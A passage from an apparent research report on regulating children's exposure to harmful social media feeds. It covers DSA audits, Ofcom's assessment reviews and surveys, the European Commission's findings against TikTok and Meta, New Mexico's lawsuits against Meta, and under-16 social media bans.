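To guard against lenient self-assessment, the Digital Services Act requires every very large platform to hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* counts 17 platforms and two search engines that needed an audit for 2023–24. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union* (2026), the Danish version of its European transparency page, offers the audit results for download, along with Snap's account of how it carried out the auditor's recommendations.

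The company chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to keep the client happy. The audit may also focus too much on process. An auditor can easily confirm that TikTok wrote an assessment, covered the required risks and has a dispersion system. Finding out whether a 13-year-old who lingers on sad videos still receives hundreds more would take the kind of testing described earlier in this report.

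One defence of the system is that companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial accounts. The Act limits the conflict of interest by forbidding fees that depend on the result, restricting the other work an auditor can do for the company, and requiring a new auditor after ten years. But financial auditors apply detailed standards that define profit or debt, while no comparable standard defines how many posts about despair a teenager's feed may contain. Even an auditor paid by the government would have to judge whether mitigation is "effective" without such a standard.

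The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of national regulators, publishes a yearly report with the Commission on common risks and ways to reduce them, but the report isn't a binding standard. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Amnesty International researcher Dittmer (2026) argues that Europe should set binding rules for platform design and make companies prove with specific evidence that they meet them. At present, regulators must prove that a company has failed to meet a vague duty. Specific limits would give auditors something to measure, but companies might then design their feeds to pass the test and leave other problems unfixed.

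Audits have not been enough to ensure good assessments. When the Commission announced its first findings on TikTok's design in February 2026, an EU official told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that investigators had found "really serious shortcomings" in several of the company's risk assessment reports. TikTok's auditors may have noticed some of the same problems, but the audits did not lead to fixes in time.

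### Ofcom's review of British assessments

Ofcom requested and received 104 assessment records in 2025. They came from large and small services and covered illegal content as well as harm to children. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) told companies to improve in five areas:

- assessing every kind of illegal and harmful content;
- analysing how features of the service contribute to the risk;
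- showing that safeguards work;
- basing decisions on relevant evidence;
- making someone responsible for the assessment.

The third and fourth are the same weaknesses that Chapman and Steinberg found in the European reports. The law firm Wiggin says Ofcom wants companies to give better evidence when they rate a risk as low, especially if the service has several features that could increase that risk. According to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025), two-thirds of companies failed to name a person responsible for making the assessment robust, and one major platform rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed.

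Resolver, which sells risk-management services, reports in its post *What Ofcom’s Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments* that Ofcom had serious concerns about how 11 companies had done their assessments, and asked five to reconsider their risk levels. All of them sent Ofcom a revised version or more information.

Ofcom's *tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026), published in May, sounds more severe. Ofcom wrote that it found "unacceptable issues" with many of the assessments and that many services had changed their risk levels after its feedback. Both accounts may be right if many records had faults but only 11 companies had especially serious ones, or if Ofcom had pressed more companies by May.

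Snap, the only large platform that Ofcom named, made "significant changes" to its risk ratings in several key areas after Ofcom intervened. Ofcom is unlikely to have pressed Snap to lower its ratings, so the originals probably understated the risk. A regulator can therefore get an assessment corrected without a fine, but the correction doesn't make a feed safer unless the company also changes the product.

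Ofcom has had less success in changing feeds. In March 2026, it asked the most popular services to make children's feeds safer. Meta agreed to extend Instagram's 13+ setting to Facebook, but TikTok and YouTube made no new commitments and maintained that their feeds were already safe for children. Ofcom's survey gives reason to doubt this. When it asked 11- to 17-year-olds about one occasion on which they had encountered harmful content, 35% said they had been scrolling their feed, the most common answer. A survey can't measure how much of a feed is harmful, though, and the companies haven't published figures to support their claim.

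Ofcom has since used its legal powers to demand details of how Meta, TikTok and YouTube detect harmful content and keep it away from children. It is also considering whether to order reports from outside experts or to observe the companies' systems remotely. Either step could produce the direct evidence the assessments lack. An expert approved by Ofcom and answering a question set by Ofcom would also have less reason than an ordinary auditor to please the company.

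The second round of British assessments should show whether companies have learned from the first. In April 2026, Ofcom asked 30 companies for more than 70 records covering 43 services by 31 July, according to its *Enforcement programme to monitor if services are meeting their children's risk assessment*. Meta, Snap, YouTube and the gaming platform Roblox have agreed to tell Ofcom whenever they complete a new assessment for a significant change to their services. The law doesn't require this, and TikTok said it would do so only where required.

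### The Commission's findings against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission has been more confrontational. In 2026, it issued five sets of preliminary findings on TikTok and Meta that concern minors. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, which the company can answer in writing after examining the Commission's file. The Commission must give the company this chance to respond before it can decide that the company broke the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

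| Date in 2026 | Company | Subject | The Commission's main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Inadequate assessment and mitigation |
| 29 April | Meta | Children under 13 on Instagram and Facebook | "Incomplete and arbitrary" risk assessment; weak age checks |
| 10 July | Meta | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook | Inadequate assessment of harm to wellbeing; ineffective mitigation |
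| 24 July | TikTok | Minors' accounts | Settings that expose minors and their posts to strangers |
| 6 November | TikTok | Rabbit holes in the For You feed | Inadequate assessment; ineffective mitigation |

The February and July findings on design concern infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations, among other features. These affect how long a child stays on an app and therefore how many posts the child sees, but the Commission did not need to show that any of the posts were harmful. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The findings on minors' accounts deal mainly with who can see what teenagers post, according to a notice from Malta's data-protection regulator (IDPC, *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of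 Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The April findings on Meta show most clearly what the Commission considers a bad assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), evidence from across the EU indicates that roughly 10–12% of children under 13 use Instagram or Facebook, which contradicts Meta's assessment. The Commission also says Meta seems to have disregarded research showing that younger children are more vulnerable. It wants Meta to change how it assesses risks and checks ages.

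The European figure of 10–12% isn't comparable with Ofcom's higher figures for British 8- to 12-year-olds, because it seems to cover all children under 13, including those too young to have a phone. Either estimate would be hard to reconcile with an assessment that treated underage use as a small problem.

The Commission also criticized Meta's tool for reporting underage users. Opening the form takes up to seven clicks, and a reported child can often keep using the service without any check. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that terms and conditions "should not be mere written statements". That position comes close to making a company's published policy legally binding, at least where the policy sets a minimum age.

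### The rabbit-hole case

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that, for its November findings, the Commission deliberately examined videos that were legal and broke none of TikTok's rules. Officials gave videos about what people eat in a day as an example of this borderline content. Investigators obtained internal documents and examined about 20,000 videos, with advice from specialists in mental health and design.

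TikTok had identified some of the dangers in its own assessments, but the Commission says the company failed to analyse them properly or reduce them enough. Officials said that dispersion did not work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "Not Interested" button stopped working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something.

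The independent tests described earlier support parts of this. Amnesty International saw no sign of dispersion on its hand-operated French accounts. Kaplan and colleagues found that a rejected topic sometimes returned once an account started watching it again. That fits the Commission's account of viewing time, although their study did not test harmful content.

Outsiders can't repeat the Commission's tests, because officials are keeping the methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. TikTok can examine and challenge the evidence, which is some protection against mistakes. According to Dittmer, the company has called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see.

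The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make its controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly. Without viewing time, the algorithm could still respond to likes, and a distressed teenager could still ask for more of the same content.

Meta may face a similar case. In April, the Commission said it was still investigating whether the design of Instagram and Facebook reinforces rabbit holes. In November, officials told reporters they were looking at companies besides TikTok but declined to name them. The Commission opened formal proceedings against Snap in March 2026, after examining the company's risk assessments for 2023 through 2025, according to EU Reporter's *Digital Services Act*. YouTube has received several requests for information about its recommender system and protection of minors.

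The process is slow. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta on these issues in May 2024 and took almost two years to reach its first findings on under-13s. Only the advertising part of the TikTok case has ended, with binding commitments in December 2025. TikTok promised to show the full content of each advert in a public archive and to update the archive faster (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*). The commitments don't require TikTok to change which ordinary videos it recommends to minors.

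## Have laws and lawsuits changed what minors are shown?

The European Commission hasn't yet decided whether TikTok's or Meta's treatment of minors broke the law. Britain is a better place to look for an effect because platforms there have had a legal duty to protect children from harmful content since 25 July 2025. Two organizations surveyed British children before and after that date, and neither found a clear fall in the share who had seen such content. U.S. courts have ordered Meta to pay large sums, but the changes they ordered seem to concern time limits and contact with strangers more than what feeds recommend.

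### What British children remember seeing

Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) compares two rounds of its Children's Online Safety Tracker. Ofcom surveyed 1,396 children aged 11 to 17 in March and April 2025 and 1,625 in November and December. The children picked what they had seen or heard online in the previous four weeks from a list of 18 to 20 descriptions based on the Online Safety Act's categories.

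The Molly Rose Foundation asked 13- to 17-year-olds what they had seen on social media in the previous week, first in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The second survey, *Children's exposure to suicide, self-harm, and eating disorder content on social media* (2026), covered 1,825 pupils at 21 schools. In this survey, "high-risk" content means posts that the Act probably covers, such as those that promote self-harm or make depression seem appealing.

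| Survey and measure | Before July 2025, share of children | After July 2025, share of children |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom: any harmful content | 70% | 73% |
| Ofcom: primary priority content | 30% | 31% |
| Ofcom: bullying | 58% | 62% |
| Ofcom: something inappropriate that left them upset, scared or uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |
| Ofcom: always or mostly happy that what they saw suited their age | 81% | 74% |
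| Molly Rose Foundation: high-risk suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content | 37% | 34% |
| Molly Rose Foundation: the same, girls only | 49% | 47% |

According to Ofcom's technical report *Children's Online Safety Tracker (COST) Wave 2*, a figure near 70% has to change by about 3.5 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The rise from 70% to 73% is smaller than that, so it doesn't show that things got worse. The rise in bullying is only just large enough to make chance unlikely.

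The fourth and fifth rows suggest opposite trends. Fewer children remembered being upset, but fewer were satisfied that what they saw suited their age. Ofcom says the drop in upset children may mean that the most extreme content has declined. Children may also become used to disturbing posts and stop describing them as upsetting.

Ofcom's figures for individual themes are mixed too. Among children old enough to be asked, the share who had seen suicide content was 6% both times. For self-harm content, Ofcom gives one earlier figure, 11%, and two later ones, 11% and 14%, so it is unclear whether the share rose. Eating disorder content was the most common type of primary priority content, at 23%, but Ofcom's descriptions of it included extreme eating and exercise, which platforms often allow.

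The Molly Rose Foundation found small falls in three of its eight types of high-risk content: posts that show self-harm, posts that make suicidal thoughts seem normal or appealing, and posts that do the same for low mood. The other five didn't change significantly. The survey could easily have missed a modest improvement overall, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other and each school surveyed only one year group. If that resemblance were slight (ρ = 0.02 in the formula for effective sample size given earlier), 1,825 pupils would be equivalent to about 670 independent ones. The two surveys differed by three points, but surveys of that effective size would have to differ by about five to rule out chance.

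Both surveys found that some children see much more high-risk content than others. In the foundation's second survey, 57% of children with low wellbeing had seen high-risk content, compared with 15% of those with high wellbeing. Among children who had seen posts encouraging suicide, 22% had seen them at least ten times in a week on a single platform.

### TikTok up, Facebook down

The averages combine platforms with very different results. Among children who recalled harmful content, the share who had seen some on TikTok rose nine points to 53%, while the share who had seen some on Facebook fell from 38% to 31%, according to Lisbon Council's *Service Associated with Recalled Exposure to Harmful Content (11-17y)* (2026), which reproduces Ofcom's data. As a share of all children surveyed, the TikTok figure rose from about 31% to 39%.

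For primary priority content, the share naming TikTok rose from 35% to 42%, while YouTube's fell from 32% to 25% and Facebook's from 30% to 23%. The shares for Instagram and Snapchat didn't change. The fall for YouTube is probably the best sign of improvement in Ofcom's data, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate, using a very different method in the test described earlier, found fewer harmful eating disorder recommendations on YouTube in 2026 than in 2024.

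More children joining TikTok can't fully explain its rise, because the share of its users who recalled harmful content there also went up. Those users may have spent more time on the app, however. In the Molly Rose Foundation's results, 76% of the children who had seen high-risk content had seen it on TikTok and 23% on Instagram.

Feeds remained the most common route to harmful content. When Ofcom asked children about one occasion on which they had seen such content, 37% in the first survey and 35% in the second said they had been scrolling their feed. The share was 57% for content seen on TikTok and 51% for Instagram. The share who came across it in comments rose from 14% to 21%, which may be connected to the increase in bullying. Only 1% said they had found the content by searching for it, so these results are less open to an objection companies often raise about audits, that the test accounts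 go looking for harmful material.

### What the surveys could have missed

A survey of whether children saw any harmful posts can miss a large drop in how many they saw. Suppose a child sees 200 posts a day, or 5,600 in four weeks, and one in 1,000 is harmful. The chance of seeing at least one harmful post is over 99%. It would still be 94% if the platform removed half of the harmful posts, and 43% if it removed nine-tenths. Harmful posts could therefore have become less common without Ofcom's figure of 73% showing it, especially as Ofcom didn't ask how often children had seen each type.

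This explanation works less well for primary priority content, because only about 30% of children recalled seeing any. If every child had the same chance of seeing such posts, halving their number would have cut that figure to about 16%. But exposure is concentrated among certain children, who might still see a few posts after a large reduction, so the expected fall is smaller. Even so, a steady 30% is hard to reconcile with a dramatic improvement. The number of types of harmful content that each child recalled also stayed at nearly five.

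Ofcom argues that errors of memory and interpretation should be similar in both rounds and so shouldn't distort the trend. That is reasonable for most such errors, but news coverage of the new law could have made children more alert to harmful content by the second round. Ofcom recruited children through parents on online survey panels, and some children may have answered with a parent nearby. The pupils surveyed by the Molly Rose Foundation answered in class, which probably made it easier to be honest about self-harm.

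Neither survey has a comparison group. Harmful content might have increased without the Act, in which case an unchanged figure would be a success. Researchers could have tested this by asking the same questions in a similar country without such a law.

Another possible explanation is that Ofcom's second round came too soon to show a larger fall. It began on 18 November 2025, less than four months after the duties took effect, when Meta was still introducing Instagram's "13+" setting. A company might reasonably need longer to rebuild a recommender system. But companies had known what Ofcom expected since April 2025, and the Molly Rose Foundation's second survey took place nine or ten months after the duties began. If four months was too soon, a larger fall should have appeared by then.

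Neither survey provides much evidence about borderline content. Auditors found that depressive content and posts that stigmatize body types made up most of the worst feeds, but Ofcom first asked about them in the second round, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. In that round, 24% of children recalled seeing depressive content and 41% recalled seeing body-stigmatizing posts.

By January 2026, 22% of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had encountered an age check that required more than stating their age, up from 10% before the duties began. Such checks can give more children the protections meant for minors, but they don't make those protections work better.

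On 22 October, Ofcom published *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), the first of the reports that the Act requires at least every three years. In its *Call for evidence* (2026), Ofcom had asked how often children encounter harmful content, what damage it does and whether the Act's categories should change. Parliament didn't list depressive or body-stigma content in the Act, and Ofcom added both under a residual category. Naming them in the Act would give companies a firmer duty to deal with posts in feeds that currently break few rules.

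### Ofcom's demands

Ofcom says it began with the highest-risk sites, including suicide forums, and with pornography sites, so it didn't concentrate on the largest platforms at first. The ten most popular pornography sites now check ages in Britain. These measures may protect children, but they don't affect what TikTok or Instagram recommends.

On 12 March 2026, the regulator wrote to Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It demanded that they stop strangers from contacting children, make children's feeds safer, assess new products before releasing them to children, and enforce their minimum ages. Not every demand applied to every service. The companies had seven weeks to reply.

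The companies offered much more to limit contact with strangers than to change their feeds. Snap agreed to adopt all of Ofcom's recommended measures against grooming, backed by strong age checks. Meta promised software to detect sexualized conversations between adults and teenagers, and Roblox promised to let parents turn off direct chat for under-16s. On feeds, only Meta offered anything new. YouTube pointed to its existing limits on repeated recommendations, and both YouTube and TikTok said their feeds were already safe for children.

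TikTok's public response barely addressed feeds. A spokesperson called it "very disappointing" that Ofcom had overlooked features such as private teen accounts, age checks and the ban on direct messages for under-16s, according to Decision Marketing's *Ofcom slams TikTok and YouTube online safety failings*.

Ofcom also left a gap by not making Snapchat a priority for safer feeds and not sending Snap the detailed questions about recommender systems that it sent to Meta, TikTok and YouTube. Yet in Ofcom's survey, the share of children naming Snapchat as a source of harmful content had risen to 31%, and feeds were the most common way children came across it on Snapchat too.

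Platforms also take time to carry out their promises. Ofcom wanted Snap to finish its changes by the end of the summer, but Snapchat was only beginning to introduce its anti-grooming measures on 6 November, according to updates listed in Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

### The TikTok investigation

After earlier requests, Ofcom opened a formal investigation of TikTok on 16 July 2026. According to The Next Web's *Ofcom opens a child safety investigation into TikTok*, the investigation concerns whether TikTok can tell which users are children and whether it keeps harmful material from those it identifies. Ofcom based the decision on its survey of children and the doubts about age inference described earlier.

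The specific duty to check ages doesn't apply to a service that bans all primary priority content for all users, so TikTok may have an answer to part of the first question. If TikTok's terms meet that condition, the case would depend more on the second. Survey responses can justify an investigation, but proving a breach will probably take records of what TikTok recommended and how its safeguards performed.

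Ofcom can fine the platform and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to make payment services or advertisers withdraw from it or internet providers block it. Ofcom expected to spend at least three months gathering evidence and said it would give an update in October. By early December 2026, it had not announced a decision or opened an equivalent public investigation of YouTube or Instagram.

### How a safety promise becomes a lawsuit

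American regulators have no equivalent of the Online Safety Act, and a federal law, Section 230, makes it hard to sue a platform over its users' posts because courts can't treat the platform as the publisher of what someone else posted. If a parent sues because Instagram failed to remove a self-harm video, the company can argue that deciding what to remove is a publisher's job and that Section 230 therefore protects it.

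States have gotten around this by suing companies over their own statements. Consumer protection laws forbid businesses from misleading customers. To win, a state generally has to show that a specific statement by the company was false or misleading and could deceive an ordinary customer. It may also have to show that the company knew, or should have known, this. The state doesn't have to prove that the company had a duty to keep any post out of a feed. If a company tells parents that teenagers rarely see self-harm content while its own research shows that they see it every day, the state can sue over that statement, which came from the company and not from a user.

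This kind of claim requires both the published policy, in which the company made a promise, and internal documents, which can show what the company knew at the time. Much of the internal evidence described earlier, including TikTok's review of its withheld safeguard, became public through lawsuits or reporting on them. That disclosure may be the most useful result of the litigation so far.

Companies' two main defences are that a statement such as "we care about safety" is too vague to be false, and that they openly admitted their protections were imperfect. Meta made the second argument after losing in New Mexico, saying it was "clear about the challenges of identifying and removing bad actors or harmful content", according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026).

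### New Mexico against Meta

New Mexico accused Meta of deception and also challenged the design of its products. In a presentation to legislators, the New Mexico Department of Justice says it "deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher" and instead targeted the company's own conduct. Meta relied on Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Prosecutors replied that Meta was responsible for its algorithms' role in spreading harmful material to children, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. The argument about algorithms is harder to separate from publishing than the deception claim is, because choosing which posts to recommend resembles an editor's work.

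The case had two phases. A jury heard the consumer protection claims from 2 February to 24 March 2026, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The jury found that Meta had misled the public about its platforms' risks to young users' mental health and about the danger of sexual exploitation. It also found that Meta had wilfully engaged in an "unconscionable" trade practice, which doubled the penalty, according to MLex.

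The jury based the penalty on 37,500 users, about a quarter of the state's teenagers, and counted one violation per user under each of the two claims. That made 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each, or $375 million. Fortune (2026) called the verdict the first by a jury in a series of child safety trials that year, and the penalty a tiny fraction of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta said it would appeal.

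In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms the community as a whole. The state wanted money, changes to how the platforms treat young users and an independent monitor, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, bringing the total in the case to nearly $942 million.

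The judge also ordered five years of changes. Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026) lists monthly limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, restrictions on notifications, tighter controls on adults who contact minors, safeguards for AI chatbots and better review of reports of child sexual abuse. A monthly limit would reduce how many posts a heavy user sees, including harmful ones. But none of the listed changes limits how many posts about self-harm or dieting a feed may recommend, so the share of harmful posts could stay the same.

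The $942 million in judgments is unlikely to force a redesign by itself. Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, and investors "seemed to shrug off" the judgments, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). At that rate, Meta earns that much in about six days. Similar judgments in many states would be harder to ignore.

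### Los Angeles, and a $25 billion judgment

On 25 March 2026, the day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a lawsuit brought by a 20-year-old woman. She said the design of their apps had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

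Because of Section 230, jurors in Los Angeles were not supposed to base liability on the content of the posts the plaintiff had seen. The verdict therefore concerns features that keep people on an app, such as endless scrolling, and doesn't establish that either company recommended harmful posts. The award is much smaller than New Mexico's, but many other families have brought similar claims.

New Mexico won a much larger judgment against Meta in October, in a separate case about what the company had told Facebook users. A jury found that Meta had wilfully misled users 43,899,720 times about their data, misinformation, hate speech and other matters, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). At $5,000 each, the violations would have cost Meta $219 billion. Judge Francis Mathew reduced the penalty to $25 billion, which will grow by 15% a year until Meta pays it.

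That case was mainly about privacy, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*, and did not focus specifically on minors. It is relevant here because the deceptions the jury considered included false assurances about hate speech. It also shows how quickly penalties can grow when a state counts every affected user. Even after the judge reduced it by almost 90%, the judgment equals about five months of Meta's 2025 profit.

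### Should courts redesign feeds?

Calvert, a legal scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, objects to New Mexico's use of nuisance law. *Lessons from New Mexico* (Calvert, 2026) argues that judges endanger free speech when they force companies to change the design of services that carry speech. Calvert contrasts the ruling with a large settlement that Meta reached voluntarily with several states.

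The objection is strongest against an order telling a company which lawful posts it may recommend. A judge who limited videos about gender or immigration, for example, would be deciding what political speech teenagers see. The objection is weaker against a cap on night-time notifications, which applies regardless of their content. This difference may help explain why the reported remedies in New Mexico do not address the content of feeds, which is the problem most audits have documented.

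A judge also has less technical help than a regulator and sees only the evidence that the two sides present. But New Mexico had no regulator like Britain's, and the court did examine Meta's internal documents.

Deception claims raise fewer concerns about speech, but a company can avoid them by promising less instead of improving its feed. A court can easily test the promise "Teenagers will not see self-harm content", but not "we aim to make such content as rare as possible". After a few expensive verdicts, lawyers may prefer the second version. British and European law avoids this problem because its duties don't depend on how a company words its promises.

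No published audit compares what Instagram recommends to teenagers in New Mexico before and after the ruling. The order is only a few months old, so it is too early to expect much difference.

### Age bans

Australia and Britain have chosen more drastic measures. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. In June 2026, Britain's technology secretary announced a ban on social media companies offering their services to under-16s, after a consultation that drew more than 116,000 responses (Kendall (2026), in *June progress statement*). The British government expects some of its new measures to take effect from spring 2027, according to Ofcom's *Open letter on reminding services of their duties under the OSA* (2026).

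Britain announced its social media ban for under-16s less than 11 months after the Online Safety Act's duties to children took effect. The timing suggests that ministers didn't expect platforms to make their feeds safe for younger teenagers soon enough. Ofcom was more positive about progress under the existing law, but its spokesperson said in *Government announces social media ban for under 16s* (2026) that "the industry needs to go much further".

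A ban has a practical advantage over every measure described so far, because nobody has to decide whether a video about sadness is supportive or harmful. It also covers borderline content, which moderation mostly leaves alone. But it still relies on the platforms, which are now required to keep under-16s out, and Ofcom says they have failed to enforce their existing age limits properly.

The first evidence from Australia is the government's report that, by mid-January 2026, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts they believed belonged to under-16s. That is more than the roughly 2.5 million Australians aged 8 to 15, because many children had accounts on several platforms. Companies could evidently find many underage users once the law required it, but the figure doesn't show how many children opened new accounts with a false age, moved to other apps or kept watching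 without logging in, which the law allows on services such as YouTube. It also doesn't show whether children now see less harmful content.

The Molly Rose Foundation, which has documented some of the worst feeds, opposes an Australian-style ban. It says a ban would probably "quickly unravel" and leave most children on platforms where harm is widespread. Instead, it wants the government to restrict personalized recommender systems unless they meet strict safety conditions.

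Whether a partly effective ban helps depends on what happens to the children who stay, especially those who claim to be adults. In Saffari and Pierri's audit of TikTok, content that the platform is meant to withhold from minors averaged about 13% of posts shown to accounts with a stated age of 13 and 30% of posts shown to accounts with a stated age of 19. If those rates applied to real children, and more than about 43% of 13-year-olds stayed on adult accounts for as long each day as before, 13-year-olds as a group would see more of this content than without a ban. If only 20% stayed, the group would see less than half as much as without a ban.

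That calculation counts every child who leaves as fully protected, although some would go to less regulated apps. It also leaves out a possible benefit, since children may use an app less once most of their friends have gone. Even a ban that works may cut isolated or struggling teenagers off from people who help them, and the privacy objections to age checks also apply to bans.

Companies may also put less effort into making feeds suitable for 14-year-olds once the ban officially excludes them. Children who get around the ban would then depend on protections that companies have no commercial reason to maintain, unless regulators keep enforcing the existing duties to children.

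A ban for under-16s does not directly protect 16- and 17-year-olds, who would still rely on the platforms' filters. In the same audit, TikTok's filter gave 16-year-olds' accounts little protection.
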